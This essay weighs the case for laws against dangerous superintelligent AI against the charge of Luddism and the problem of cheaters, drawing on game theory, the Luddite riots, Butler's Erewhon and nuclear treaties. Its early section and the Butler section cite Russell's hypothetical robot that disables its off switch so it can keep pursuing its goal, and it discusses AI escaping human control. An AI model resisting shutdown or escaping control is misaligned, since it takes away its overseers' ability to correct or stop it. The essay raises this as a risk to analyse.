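# Rules against dangerous superintelligent machines, the charge of Luddism, and the problem of those who would not comply

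## The argument for rules and the two objections to it

A superintelligence is an AI system that outperforms humans at most or all cognitive tasks. Some people expect one within about twenty years, and many of them conclude that companies or governments need rules to stop anyone from building a dangerous one. Critics usually raise two objections. The Luddite objection is that supporters of rules, like the English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s, are hostile to technology for irrational or self-interested reasons. The non-compliance objection is that rules would fail even if the machines are dangerous, because anyone who broke the rules would gain the technology and the advantage that comes with it.

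Definitions of superintelligence vary. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a system that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant domains. The definition in a September 2026 bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar also covers any system capable of planning and carrying out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). A system could meet that test and still be worse than people at plenty of ordinary work.

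### The argument in four steps

1. Machines may surpass human intelligence within about twenty years.
2. Some such machines would be dangerous.
3. Rules could prevent people from building the dangerous ones.
4. So the world needs such rules.

Step 1 claims only that machines "may" get there, so a poor forecasting record would weaken it but not refute it. Step 4 does not quite follow from the other steps. A rule can prevent one harm and still do more harm than good overall, so the argument needs a further premise about the rule's downsides.

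In Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the standard explanation of why a very capable machine would be dangerous, which is that it may become extremely good at achieving something other than what people want. His example is a robot whose only purpose is to fetch coffee. The robot cannot fetch coffee if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to disable its off switch, even without malice or consciousness. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) defines the resulting danger, loss of control, as losing the ability to meaningfully constrain a system's behaviour. Misuse is a separate danger, in which the machine does exactly what its user asks. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) includes the risk that people without expert training use AI to create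 weapons of mass destruction.

The word "some" in step 2 matters because a safe superintelligent machine may be possible. Russell thought a safe design feasible, though not easy. A machine that is uncertain what humans value has a reason to let them switch it off, because their reaching for the switch is evidence about what they value. If that works, a rule could require safe design and restrict nothing else. The difficulty is writing the rule in time. In Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, the neuroscientist Christof Koch quotes the mathematician I. J. Good, who pointed out in 1965 that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at all such activities could design better machines still. Researchers now call this process, when repeated, "recursive self-improvement". If it happens quickly, a legislature that waits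 for the first superintelligence may have very little time to write rules.

### What a rule could demand

A pause, or moratorium, halts a defined kind of AI development for a fixed time or until some condition is met. A ban has no planned end. Pacing slows the growth of capabilities without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) also counts pausing as a form of pacing. Relinquishment means deliberately giving up certain kinds of research and technology, and is the programmer Bill Joy's term, from 2000.

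The labels on proposals can mislead. The 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, which Roussel and colleagues quote, calls for a "prohibition" that is in effect a pause with a demanding condition. It would end once scientists broadly agreed that developers could proceed safely and keep control, and once the public strongly supported the work. The Sanders–Casar bill contains both a permanent prohibition on superintelligence and a pause in work on the most advanced systems, which would last only until a new federal department had written safety rules. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus opposes the bill because of the difference between the two. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) allows that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years, but rejects a permanent ban by one country.

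Any such rule has to identify the systems it covers. Legislators often aim at frontier AI, the most capable general systems at a given time. Nobody can measure a system's intelligence before it exists, so they may use training compute as a stand-in. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, for example 10^25.

A binding rule also carries a penalty, unlike a voluntary promise, which a company can withdraw. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, the penalty could reach 20 years in prison.

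### Three versions of the Luddite objection

The charge about motives is the oldest use of the word. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, used to hand out an annual Luddite Award, and ITIF (2015) explained that its purpose was to show how "misunderstood self-interest or misbegotten ideology can stifle progress". The next award went to "alarmists" about an AI apocalypse, a group that included Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. Yet in the announcement by ITIF (2016) the foundation's president, Robert Atkinson, said that of course neither was personally a Luddite, and complained about the effect of their words instead. That concession gives up the charge about motives. (The charge may not even fit the original Luddites: Fortune (2023) describes them as skilled users of textile technology whose quarrel was with the industrialists.)

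Motives cannot refute step 2, since a self-interested person can be right about a danger. But they do affect how much weight a listener should give a warning he or she cannot check. The best answer is therefore testimony from people who stand to lose by the rule. Cappelletti names an OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer among the bill's supporters, and both earn their living from the work it would restrict. A company's endorsement is weaker evidence, because costly rules can keep smaller competitors out.

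A better version of the objection is that people have feared new technologies before and the fears proved wrong, so this one probably will too. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) lists one example of this argument, that AI has existed for 65 years without destroying humanity. One way to test the argument is to count past false alarms. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner looked for cases in which regulators had acted against a risk that turned out to be minor or unreal. According to PreventionWeb's summary, they examined 88 alleged false alarms and found only four clear ones. A hostile review from Cambridge Network objects that a case counted only if regulators had taken preventive action and Hansen and Tickner were highly confident that the risk was low, which leaves out every groundless scare that never led to regulation. The criticism is fair, and four is surely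 too low as a count of mistaken fears. But the Luddite objection is about mistaken rules, and the figure is more relevant as a count of those.

Even a perfect count of past fears would have limited force here, because nobody would survive to record a fear of extinction that came true. Earlier machines also had no capacity to resist the people who ran them, and Russell's argument depends on that capacity. Past false alarms are good evidence against a vague unease about novelty, but an objector to a specific mechanism has to show where it breaks down. Confident reassurance also has a poor record. In his Scientific American essay, Russell recalls that Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" the day before Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction.

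The version about forgone benefits is the hardest to dismiss because it doesn't rely on insult or analogy. ITIF argued that faster AI development would raise productivity and wages, and that alarm would discourage the investment behind it. The answer depends on how long the rule lasts. Suppose superintelligence would bring equal benefits every year for a century and a catastrophe would forfeit all of them. A one-year delay would forfeit about a hundredth of the total, so it is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of catastrophe by more than about one percentage point. This ignores people who would die during the year but whom the technology would have saved, and anything a catastrophe would destroy besides the benefits. A permanent ban would forfeit all the benefits, so its supporters have to believe that the machines would do more harm than good however much safety research improved.

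It also depends on what the rule covers. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) makes the benefits argument by saying that AI already in use has, by the sponsors' own account, the traits the bill would ban. If so, the public would lose tools it now has, and the loss would no longer be speculative.

### Three kinds of non-complier

Rival companies are the easiest to deal with. A company that stops alone falls behind those that carry on, and Koch expected such competition to drive engineers to build ever smarter machines. This is a serious problem for a voluntary promise, but a national law can largely remove it by requiring every company within the state's reach to stop.

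*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) notes that nobody outside an arms control agreement can force a state to comply, so states generally rely on reciprocity, each keeping its side because the others keep theirs. Critics of a moratorium therefore predict that one country's restraint would "hand an enormous advantage to China", a phrase Roussel and colleagues quote from the American Enterprise Institute.

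Gan models how fast a country would lose its lead if it stopped alone. In the model, the follower starts six months behind and draws 81% of its initial progress from what the leader has already discovered. That source shrinks as the gap closes, so the halted leader would stay ahead for about twelve months. The inputs are illustrative, not measurements of any country, but the result suggests that the objection overstates how much a country would lose by pausing alone for a short time and is right about a long pause.

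The third group is secret violators, who sign a treaty and benefit from everyone else's restraint while privately building the banned machines. Suspicion alone can undermine the treaty, because a state that assumes the others are cheating has a reason to cheat as well. This makes verification important, because it lets parties check that the others are keeping the agreement.

Inspectors under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty could tell missile types apart by their neutron signatures. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that AI has no comparable test for harmful outcomes before they occur. Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful because they think a superintelligence project would look different from civilian AI and be separate from the rest of the economy. Under those conditions, states can inspect one another without exposing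 too many other secrets. Their argument is weaker if superintelligence is developed from the same general models that companies sell, because inspectors would then need access to ordinary commercial data centres.

### Why the payoffs matter

The rival-state form assumes that building is each side's best move whatever the other does. A small example shows when that is true. Two parties each choose whether to hold back or build, and each number is the payoff to the party choosing the row.

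| | Other restrains | Other builds |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3 | 0 |
| Build | 4 or 2 | 1 |

Suppose two parties face a prisoner's dilemma over whether to build a superintelligent machine. Each gets 3 if both refrain and 1 if both build. If only one builds, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each party does better by building whatever the other does, so both build and get 1 each instead of 3.

Now suppose that building alone has a payoff of only 2, because the builder shares the danger. Each party then does better to restrain itself if the other does, by 3 to 2, but still does better to build if the other builds. Game theorists call this an assurance game, a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. It has two stable outcomes, mutual restraint and mutual building, and which one results depends on how confident each party is that the other will restrain itself. If one party thinks this has probability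 q, its expected payoff is 3q from restraint and 2q + (1 − q) from building, so restraint is better once q exceeds one half. Verification can raise q above that threshold without changing the payoffs.

Abraham and colleagues derive a condition that determines which kind of game two equally matched countries are playing when they race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can substitute for humans in most or all economic and military work. Let A be the value of arriving first, B the value of arriving second, x the chance that a cautious country still beats a hasty one, and c the harm that both suffer if either hurries. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − x)(A − B) exceeds c, and a coordination game of the assurance type when c is larger. If A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, the dividing line is c = 2.

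Roussel and colleagues assume that racing carries a 15% risk of disaster, and they compare how bad that disaster would be with how good it would be to win safely. For two equal rivals in a winner-takes-all contest with little technological uncertainty, their formulas give a pure race if disaster is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, the rivals are in an assurance game. Above about 8.9 times, each would pause even if the other raced.

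Katzke and Futerman argue that the case for racing undermines itself. Its advocates say that superintelligence would overpower any military, but a machine that powerful would also threaten the state that built it if that state lost control. Advocates therefore cannot consistently claim that the advantage is enormous and the shared danger small. This is a good argument, but one of the authors' own examples shows that it does not guarantee restraint. A state that sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own project, and a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if it holds back, will build if it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control.

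The two-by-two table also omits differences between rivals, who are rarely equal. Roussel and colleagues find cases in which the leader would rather pause while the laggard would rather race. States also have moves that the table leaves out, such as sabotage. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the United States and China and finds that mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome of a single round. Repetition usually makes cooperation easier, since a state that cheats can expect retaliation in later rounds. But Abraham and colleagues point out that the arrival of AGI ends the game, so repetition helps less as AGI seems closer.

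### Deterring a secret violator

Inside an agreement, the temptation to cheat depends on the odds. Let d be the chance that inspectors detect a violation, P the penalty, and G the gain from cheating undetected, with both amounts measured against what the party would have had by complying. Cheating does not pay when

dP > (1 − d)G,

which is the same as d > G/(G + P). With G = 10 and P = 30, detection must exceed 25%. Inspectors need not be close to infallible, provided that the penalty is heavy compared with the prize. Raise the gain to 90, as someone might who thinks superintelligence brings lasting dominance, and the requirement becomes 75%.

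Gan's agreement game has different payoffs but a similar threshold. Complying is worth 2.5, advancing undetected is worth 3.2, and the open race that follows detection is worth 1.0. G is therefore 0.7, P is 1.5, and the threshold is about 32%.

The inequality concerns incentives, and a party that cheats anyway will often succeed, 68% of the time at Gan's threshold. If one success could be catastrophic, the parties will want far better detection than deterrence requires.

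The formula also assumes a penalty. RAND's *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* examines the likelihood that the risk of detection alone will not deter a violator, who must also fear consequences that outweigh the gain. In Gan's game, the penalty is that the other side resumes development. This threat is believable only because the other side's payoff is higher if it resumes (1.0) than if it holds back while the cheat advances (0.6). Inspectors can also report violations that did not happen. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) describes inspection models that include these false alarms. A false alarm could end an agreement that everyone was keeping.

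Detection also does little good if it comes after the cheat has overtaken everyone else. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months even during a pause, so a secret project would need 12 months to catch the frozen leader if it began at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it began after a year and 5.7 if it began after two. Inspectors have to work faster as that window shrinks, and in the example, after month 18.9, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to its parties. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to month 31.8, while doubling it would rule the agreement out from the start. These dates assume that even a temporary lead is decisive. If only finishing first counted, the follower's cheating would not be decisive in this example, because the leader would still finish first after the scheduled restart.

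## 1811 to 1872: the Luddites and the first proposal to ban machines

The Luddites broke machines, mostly between 1811 and 1813, to protect their pay and their trades. They signed threatening letters in the name of Ned Ludd, an apprentice who, according to legend, had smashed his knitting frame with a hammer. In 1863 the English novelist Samuel Butler called for the destruction of machines for a different reason, the fear that they might supplant humanity.

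### What the Luddites broke and what they spared

The protests began in Nottinghamshire among framework knitters, who made stockings on frames that most of them rented. Merchants called hosiers gave them work and paid by the piece. Less skilled workers could use newer, wider frames to knit flat sheets of cloth, which were cut up and sewn into cheap stockings. *Engines of Mischief* (Randall, 2006) describes how knitters at first slipped into workshops and removed the jack-wires, which stopped the frames without ruining them. Then, on 11 March 1811, a crowd in the village of Arnold broke fifty frames.

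The knitters had long accepted wide frames for making pantaloons, and objected only to their use for stockings. When they stormed a house at Bulwell that November, they smashed the wide frames and left the standard ones alone. (They also smashed the furniture, in revenge for a man whom the defenders had shot.)

In Yorkshire, the machine itself threatened the croppers, who finished woollen cloth by trimming its surface with hand shears that weighed forty or fifty pounds (Binfield, 2004, *Writings of the Luddites*). The shearing frame did the same job but required less skill. From February 1812, men with blackened faces broke shearing frames in the small workshops around Huddersfield. James Brook of Honley had already dismantled his frame, but they smashed it anyway and left his hand shears undamaged. At another workshop, however, they destroyed thirty pairs of shears.

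In Lancashire and Cheshire, workers attacked steam-powered looms, often at the same time as food riots. On 24 April 1812, rioters burned down a mill at Westhoughton with about 170 looms. War had closed export markets, and bad harvests had made food expensive. Binfield thinks machines were the most accessible target for the workers' anger, not its main cause.

### Old rules, new agreements and a failed bill

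The Luddites believed that much of what they wanted was already law. The knitters relied on a charter from Charles II, which in their view allowed only stockings knitted in one piece and permitted the destruction of frames that made "spurious articles". The croppers had a firmer case, because the gig mill, a machine that raised the surface of the cloth before shearing, had been illegal since the reign of Edward VI in the sixteenth century. Parliament repealed the old rules for the woollen trade in 1809, after a campaign by manufacturers. States had therefore banned particular machines long before Butler's proposal.

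The knitters also tried voluntary agreement. In March 1811 a meeting of Nottingham hosiers recommended a return to the old prices for properly made stockings. The arrangement seems to have held for the summer and then collapsed as trade worsened. In November some hosiers agreed to better terms, and the workmen published the names of the firms that had signed, implying that those firms' property was now safe. But nobody could enforce the terms across the trade. Randall blames both the country hosiers who went on underpaying and the powerful city hosiers who resisted any compromise.

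This is the non-compliance objection on a small scale, and it applied to machines as well as to wages. Small Yorkshire workshops reluctantly bought shearing frames because the large mills that used them had much lower costs. The Luddites could frighten a workshop owner into giving up his frame, but he had to bring it back or lose his business as long as the fortified mills kept theirs running. Hobsbawm (1952), in *The machine breakers*, thinks most manufacturers first adopted new machines defensively, to avoid bankruptcy.

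Only a law could have bound everyone. In the spring of 1812 the knitters gathered more than 10,000 signatures within days for a bill to prevent "frauds and abuses" in their trade. Parliament weakened the bill, and in July the House of Lords rejected it. Lord Sidmouth hoped that nobody would attempt to introduce such a principle again.

### The death penalty and the York trials

An Act of 1788 punished frame-breaking with up to fourteen years' transportation to a penal colony. The UK Parliament's *Frame Breaking Act*, which received royal assent on 20 March 1812, raised the penalty to death. It covered only the stocking and lace trades and was due to expire on 1 March 1814. It also required anyone in charge of someone else's frame to tell the owner within 24 hours of learning of any damage, and to go before a magistrate within 48 hours.

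Lord Byron opposed the bill in the House of Lords. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, he said that one man on an improved frame did the work of many, that the others were left to starve, and that the cloth it made was worse.

George Coldham, the town clerk of Nottingham, wanted the Luddites suppressed but had a more practical objection. He warned the Home Secretary that his informers would stop helping if their evidence could hang a man. A heavier penalty could therefore make detection less likely. Randall agrees that the Act was useless for prosecutions, but he thinks that, together with the extra troops, it frightened the East Midlands into an uneasy quiet.

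Counts of those troops vary because they include different forces. Hobsbawm gives 12,000, more than Wellington took to the Peninsula in 1808. Randall's figures for the troops under the three generals in the north and Midlands total about 13,000, and he cites an estimate of perhaps 35,000 including the local militia.

In April 1812 the mill owner William Cartwright and a few soldiers fought off a large attack on Rawfolds mill in Yorkshire, fatally wounding two men. Later that month Luddites shot dead another mill owner, William Horsfall. A special court met at York in January 1813, and the published *Report of proceedings under Commissions of Oyer & Terminer and Gaol Delivery* covers sixty-four accused. Three men were hanged on 8 January for Horsfall's murder.

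Four days later the judge, Baron Thomson, condemned fifteen more men. According to the text of his sentences in Luddite Bicentenary's *12th January 1813* (2013), only five had been convicted over the attack on Rawfolds. The other ten had committed robbery or burglary, some of them in raids for weapons. One of the ten, John Lumb, later had his sentence changed to transportation for life. Fourteen of the fifteen were therefore hanged, or seventeen men including the murderers. Six others received seven years' transportation for their part in administering an illegal oath. The new Act was not used in any of these cases because it did not protect machinery for finishing woollen cloth. Some accounts say that 60 to 70 Luddites were hanged nationally, which would require at least 43 executions outside York.

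As he passed sentence, the judge, Thomson, told the condemned men that their belief that machinery harmed hand workers was a "strange delusion", and that "a grosser delusion never could be entertained". This is an early form of the Luddite objection.

Repression was only one reason the movement faded. Binfield also credits the end of the government's wartime trade restrictions, some concessions on wages and machines, and cheaper food. Attacks later resumed, and in June 1816 men destroyed 55 lace frames at Loughborough, according to History of Information. Parliament had repealed the 1812 Act in December 1813 and made transportation for life the maximum penalty, but it restored the death penalty in 1817.

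### How historians read them

Hobsbawm called much machine-breaking "collective bargaining by riot", a way for workers to put pressure on employers in pay disputes. Knitters worked in scattered cottages and had no strike funds, so an ordinary strike was hard to organise and easy to undermine. Macmillan's *The English Luddites and Machine Breaking* adds that a law of 1799 had banned trade unions. Breaking a frame guaranteed a stoppage and cost the owner capital.

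Hobsbawm accepts that some workers opposed labour-saving machines as such, but finds this hostility surprisingly weak in practice. The Lancashire rioters of 1778–80 spared spinning jennies with up to 24 spindles and destroyed the larger ones, which were suitable only for factories. He also argues that machine-breaking sometimes worked, contrary to common belief. After farm labourers wrecked threshing machines across England in 1830, the machines did not return on anything like the old scale. He admits he cannot tell how much of this was due to the labourers and how much to farmers who had never much wanted the machines.

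"Bargaining" fits Nottinghamshire better than Yorkshire, where the croppers faced the end of their trade and had little left to negotiate. Historians also disagree about how political the Luddites were. E. P. Thompson saw a movement on the edge of revolution, while Malcolm Thomis saw a calculated industrial policy with no substantive link to radical politics. Randall sees a mixture of the two that changed with time and place. Binfield's edition of the Luddites' letters and songs supports this view. The Nottinghamshire writers appealed to custom and the charter, while those in Yorkshire threatened first employers and later the authorities.

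The journalist Brian Merchant brought this revised picture to a wide audience in *Blood in the Machine* (2023), which compares the early factory owners with today's technology companies. None of these writers thinks the Luddites hated machines blindly, and the evidence about which machines they spared is enough to show that they didn't. It doesn't show whether Parliament should have given them what they wanted.

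### Who lost and who gained

Robert Skidelsky, in Project Syndicate (2014), gives the usual answer to that question, which is that the Luddites' plight deserved sympathy but the future lay with machine production. In the long run this is hard to deny, because mechanisation made cloth cheap and eventually helped to raise wages.

The long-run gains took decades to reach workers, however. The economic historian Robert Allen, in *Engels' Pause* (2009), estimates that output per British worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840 while real wages rose by only 12%. Wages caught up after that, too late to help most people who were already adults in 1812.

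Losses within the affected trades were much worse than the average. Thompson's *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963) reports that in 1817, of 3,378 Yorkshire croppers, 1,170 had no work and 1,445 had only partial employment, together more than three quarters of the trade. A handloom weaver in Bolton might have earned six shillings a day in 1792, but by 1826 he earned less than six shillings a week, a fall of over 80% if he worked six days. Power looms cannot explain all of this fall, since they became viable only around 1811, when weavers' rates were already falling.

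The economist David Ricardo concluded in 1821 that workers who thought machinery often harmed their interests were not simply prejudiced. He was right about the croppers, and Baron Thomson was wrong. The gains went first to mill owners and cloth buyers, and nobody used them to compensate the men who had lost their livelihoods.

### How the name became an insult

In February 1812 the Leeds Mercury was still explaining to its readers that "Luddites" was a slang term for the machine breakers. Randall attributes the word's modern association with unthinking hostility to technology to Victorian pride in industry. The best-known picture of the Luddites at work is a fake. Hargreaves (2012), in *Yorkshire Luddism*, points out that it shows a Jacquard loom, which nobody used in Britain until the 1820s at the earliest, and traces the background to an 1844 magazine.

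In 1959 the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow called literary intellectuals "natural Luddites", although they broke no machines and their wages were not at risk. The word is now applied even to people who forget to unmute on a video call, an example from Origins' *The Fourth Industrial Revolution and the Ghosts of Ned Ludd*. Binfield thinks any use outside the historical context is a mistake.

Some writers adopted the insult. The novelist Thomas Pynchon answered Snow in a 1984 essay, *Is It O.K. to Be a Luddite?*, which treats Ned Ludd as a folk hero who stood up to concentrated capital and to machines that put people out of work. Pynchon expected the next great challenge to come when research in artificial intelligence, molecular biology and robotics converged.

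The neo-Luddites of the 1990s went further. In her 1990 manifesto, Chellis Glendinning denied that they opposed technology as such, but she proposed dismantling whole classes of it, including nuclear, genetic and computer technologies. Kirkpatrick Sale, who wrote a history of the original movement, smashed a computer on a New York stage in 1995. The broad sense of "Luddite" fits these people far better than it fits the original knitters, who wanted stockings made in one piece. Later uses of the word include the Luddite Award and the "new Luddite challenge", a label for the views of the bomber Theodore Kaczynski.

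### Samuel Butler's war on machines

Butler was a 27-year-old sheep farmer in New Zealand when *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper, printed his letter "Darwin among the Machines" on 13 June 1863. He applied the theory of evolution, published four years earlier, to machinery. He argued that machines were improving far faster than animals ever had, and that people acted as the selectors by building and keeping the better ones. In time, he wrote, people would be to machines what horses and dogs are to people, well looked after but no longer in charge. He called for an immediate "war to the death" to destroy every machine of every sort.

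He anticipated the reply that this was impossible. If so, he wrote, the harm was already done and people were already servants. The answer is clever but doesn't help, because telling people to give up their machines is useless if they cannot, even if he was right about their servitude.

Butler developed the idea in his novel *Erewhon* (1872). A traveller finds a country whose people long ago destroyed every machine invented in the preceding 271 years. A scholar's treatise had persuaded them to do so, and the novel gives long extracts from it as "The Book of the Machines".

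The scholar first argues that the lack of consciousness in present machines proves little about later ones, because the earth was once hot and lifeless, and nobody who saw it then would have predicted conscious beings. He adds that animals took millions of years to develop, while machines have been transformed in a thousand. He answers the objection that machines cannot reproduce without human help by saying that red clover cannot reproduce without bees.

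He then argues that competition drives people to keep improving machines even if the outcome will be bad for everyone. Machines cannot struggle for survival themselves, but people do it for them, because anyone who fails to adopt the best machinery falls behind those who do. This is an early version of the modern argument about an AI race.

The scholar says he fears how quickly machines are turning into something else, not any existing machine. So he wants the most advanced ones destroyed now, although he admits they are harmless. He also admits that the population has grown because of steam power, and that withdrawing it suddenly would bring anarchy.

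The novel also includes a reply, whose author calls man a "machinate mammal" and machines extra limbs that he keeps outside his body. A spade lengthens the forearm, so destroying machines would be a kind of amputation. Butler had made a similar case in *The Press* in 1865, and he evidently found both sides worth arguing. The reply works for a spade, which does nothing until someone picks it up. It is much weaker for a machine that chooses its own means to an end. Stuart Russell's coffee-fetching robot, unlike a limb, has a reason to resist its owner by disabling its off switch.

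Erewhon's ban is satire, but the details are shrewd. The Erewhonians settled on the 271-year cutoff after years of arguing over a type of mangle, a laundry press, which was narrowly banned. Civil war over the machines killed half the population. The authorities treat invention as a serious crime, and they jail the traveller after finding his watch. Mountains also cut Erewhon off from any rival that might have kept its machines, an advantage no modern state has.

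### Is a rule against superintelligence Luddite?

A rule against superintelligent machines is Luddite in some respects. The knitters wanted to restrict one use of one machine, and they asked Parliament for a rule that would bind competitors who ignored voluntary agreements. Supporters of a superintelligence rule want much the same. But so does anyone who supports a safety standard for cars, and "Luddite" is not a criticism if that is all it means.

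The Luddites had better evidence of harm than supporters of a superintelligence rule have. The croppers could point to the machine that was taking their work, while supporters of the rule are predicting what a machine that does not yet exist would do. But the Luddites' losses were smaller, and a willing government could have compensated them out of the gains from mechanisation, whereas human extinction would leave nobody to compensate. The usual reply to the Luddites, that everyone was better off in the end, depends on people surviving to benefit.

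The two cases also differ in who would be harmed. Shearing frames hurt croppers and enriched mill owners, so each side's opinion of the machine matched its financial interest. A superintelligence that escaped control would endanger its developers too, and opinions about it follow income less closely. A rule to protect programmers or illustrators from cheaper AI competition would be easier to explain by self-interest, and it really would resemble the knitters' bill.

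The Luddites turned to force largely because the state sided with their employers. Hobsbawm thinks that innovating manufacturers prevailed through the state, even though most of public opinion was against them. Anyone who wants a ban on superintelligence needs the state on their side. If legislators refuse, breaking machines in one country would do little about the machines in another, just as the raids on small workshops did little about the fortified mills.

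The croppers said that shearing frames would destroy their trade, and they were right, so the Luddites are a poor example of a false alarm. Critics of a ban would do better to cite them as an example of the benefits a ban can prevent. If Parliament had permanently outlawed the shearing frame, generations of people would have paid more for cloth to protect the income of a few thousand men, though a halt of a year or two would have cost buyers little.

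## 1946 to 1997: what weapons treaties and a research moratorium showed about restraint

Because states have rivals, governments since 1946 have tried to give up dangerous technologies by agreement. Supporters of rules for AI cite the successes and critics the cheating, often in the same treaties. Governments rejected one sweeping plan for nuclear technology, then signed treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons that differed widely in how much inspection they allowed. In 1974 biologists also halted some of their own experiments, though no law required it.

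### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946 the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission to find ways of confining atomic energy to peaceful uses. The United States, then the only country with the bomb, made its first detailed proposal in the Acheson–Lilienthal report that March. The report came largely from a panel of consultants that included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) explains that the panel assumed inspection alone would fail. A plant that makes reactor fuel can also make bomb material, so an inspector in a national plant would have to guess what the owner intended. The panel therefore wanted an international Atomic Development Authority to own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant itself. Any such plant run by anyone else would then be a violation, whatever its stated purpose.

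The panel also planned to spread the Authority's plants across many countries, so that if the scheme collapsed and governments seized whatever was on their soil, none would have a decisive head start. The planners thought it almost impossible to hide a complete bomb-making process from mine to weapon, according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*. They also believed they could safeguard fuel by "denaturing" it so that nobody could use it in a bomb, which Zaidi and Dafoe point out is not technically possible.

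Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen as negotiator, presented a tougher version on 14 June. His speech, in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), lists five offences, from possessing a bomb to running a dangerous project without a licence. Baruch wanted punishment to be certain and the great powers to give up their Security Council veto on atomic matters, because otherwise any of them could block a penalty against itself. He estimated that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, which left little time for debate. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the controls were working.

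Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would ban atomic bombs and destroy existing ones within three months, and controls would come afterwards. Each country's own laws would set the penalties, and the veto would stay.

Each side was asking the other to make the first concession. The first stage of Baruch's plan was a survey of raw materials, so the Soviet Union would have revealed secrets while the Americans still had their bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto" because the Americans could have quit partway through and lost little. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have disarmed before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building bombs.

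On 30 December, as Kihss (1946) reported in the New York Herald Tribune, the commission adopted the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, and the plan went no further. The Soviet Union first tested an atomic bomb in August 1949. The combined American and Soviet stock of bombs grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

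Better terms might not have saved the plan. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* quotes Gromyko's recollection, forty years later, that Stalin would never have given up his bomb and understood that Truman would not give up his. Stalin may have wanted the bomb whatever the Americans did, in which case no treaty could have satisfied him. Or he may have wanted it because he was sure they would keep theirs, which would make this an assurance game in which confidence had fallen to nearly zero. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* gives some support to the first reading. It describes a Soviet diplomat telling one of Baruch's aides that his government wanted to pursue its policies without any outside control. The Americans were hardly more sincere. Zaidi and Dafoe write that by mid-1946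 they were negotiating only for propaganda.

The plan is weak evidence that cheating defeats rules, because it failed before any rules were in force. It is better evidence that fairness matters when proposing them. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one nation's technological lead. An American proposal to freeze AI while American companies are ahead would have the same problem.

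### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

In *The President's News Conference*, Kennedy (1963) said he was haunted by the thought that there might be ten nuclear powers instead of four by 1970, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He could imagine a later president facing as many as 25. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) counts nine nuclear powers.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 could keep their weapons but promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The other parties promised never to acquire any, and in return gained access to peaceful nuclear technology. The treaty has 191 parties, according to *Divisions Among Nuclear States Mar NPT Meeting* (Kimball, 2025).

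The International Atomic Energy Agency checks the promise by accounting for nuclear material. A state without the bomb declares what it has, and inspectors measure, seal and film it to make sure none has gone missing. They treat 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. For two decades they mostly checked what governments had declared, and Iraq exploited this by running a secret enrichment programme, partly at a site they regularly visited. Inspectors learned the programme's extent only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. In 1997 the agency introduced an Additional Protocol that gives inspectors wider access and lets them look for traces of undeclared work, but states can decline to sign it.

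North Korea is the best example for the view that countries can gain by cheating on a treaty. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, and in 1992 inspectors' samples indicated that it had separated more plutonium than it admitted. It announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. Years of sanctions have not made it disarm, and SIPRI estimates that it now has about 60 warheads.

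Other violators fared worse. Libya gave up a secret programme in 2003 under American and British pressure, and Israel bombed an undeclared Syrian reactor in 2007. Iran hid an enrichment plant until 2002 and later enriched uranium to near weapons grade. The United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran has not let inspectors into them since, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026). Arms Control Today's *States Gather for 11th NPT Review Conference* (2026) adds that the full-scale American and Israeli attack of 28 February 2026 made resuming inspections even harder. Bombing a suspected violator can therefore destroy equipment but also end the inspections that would show what is left.

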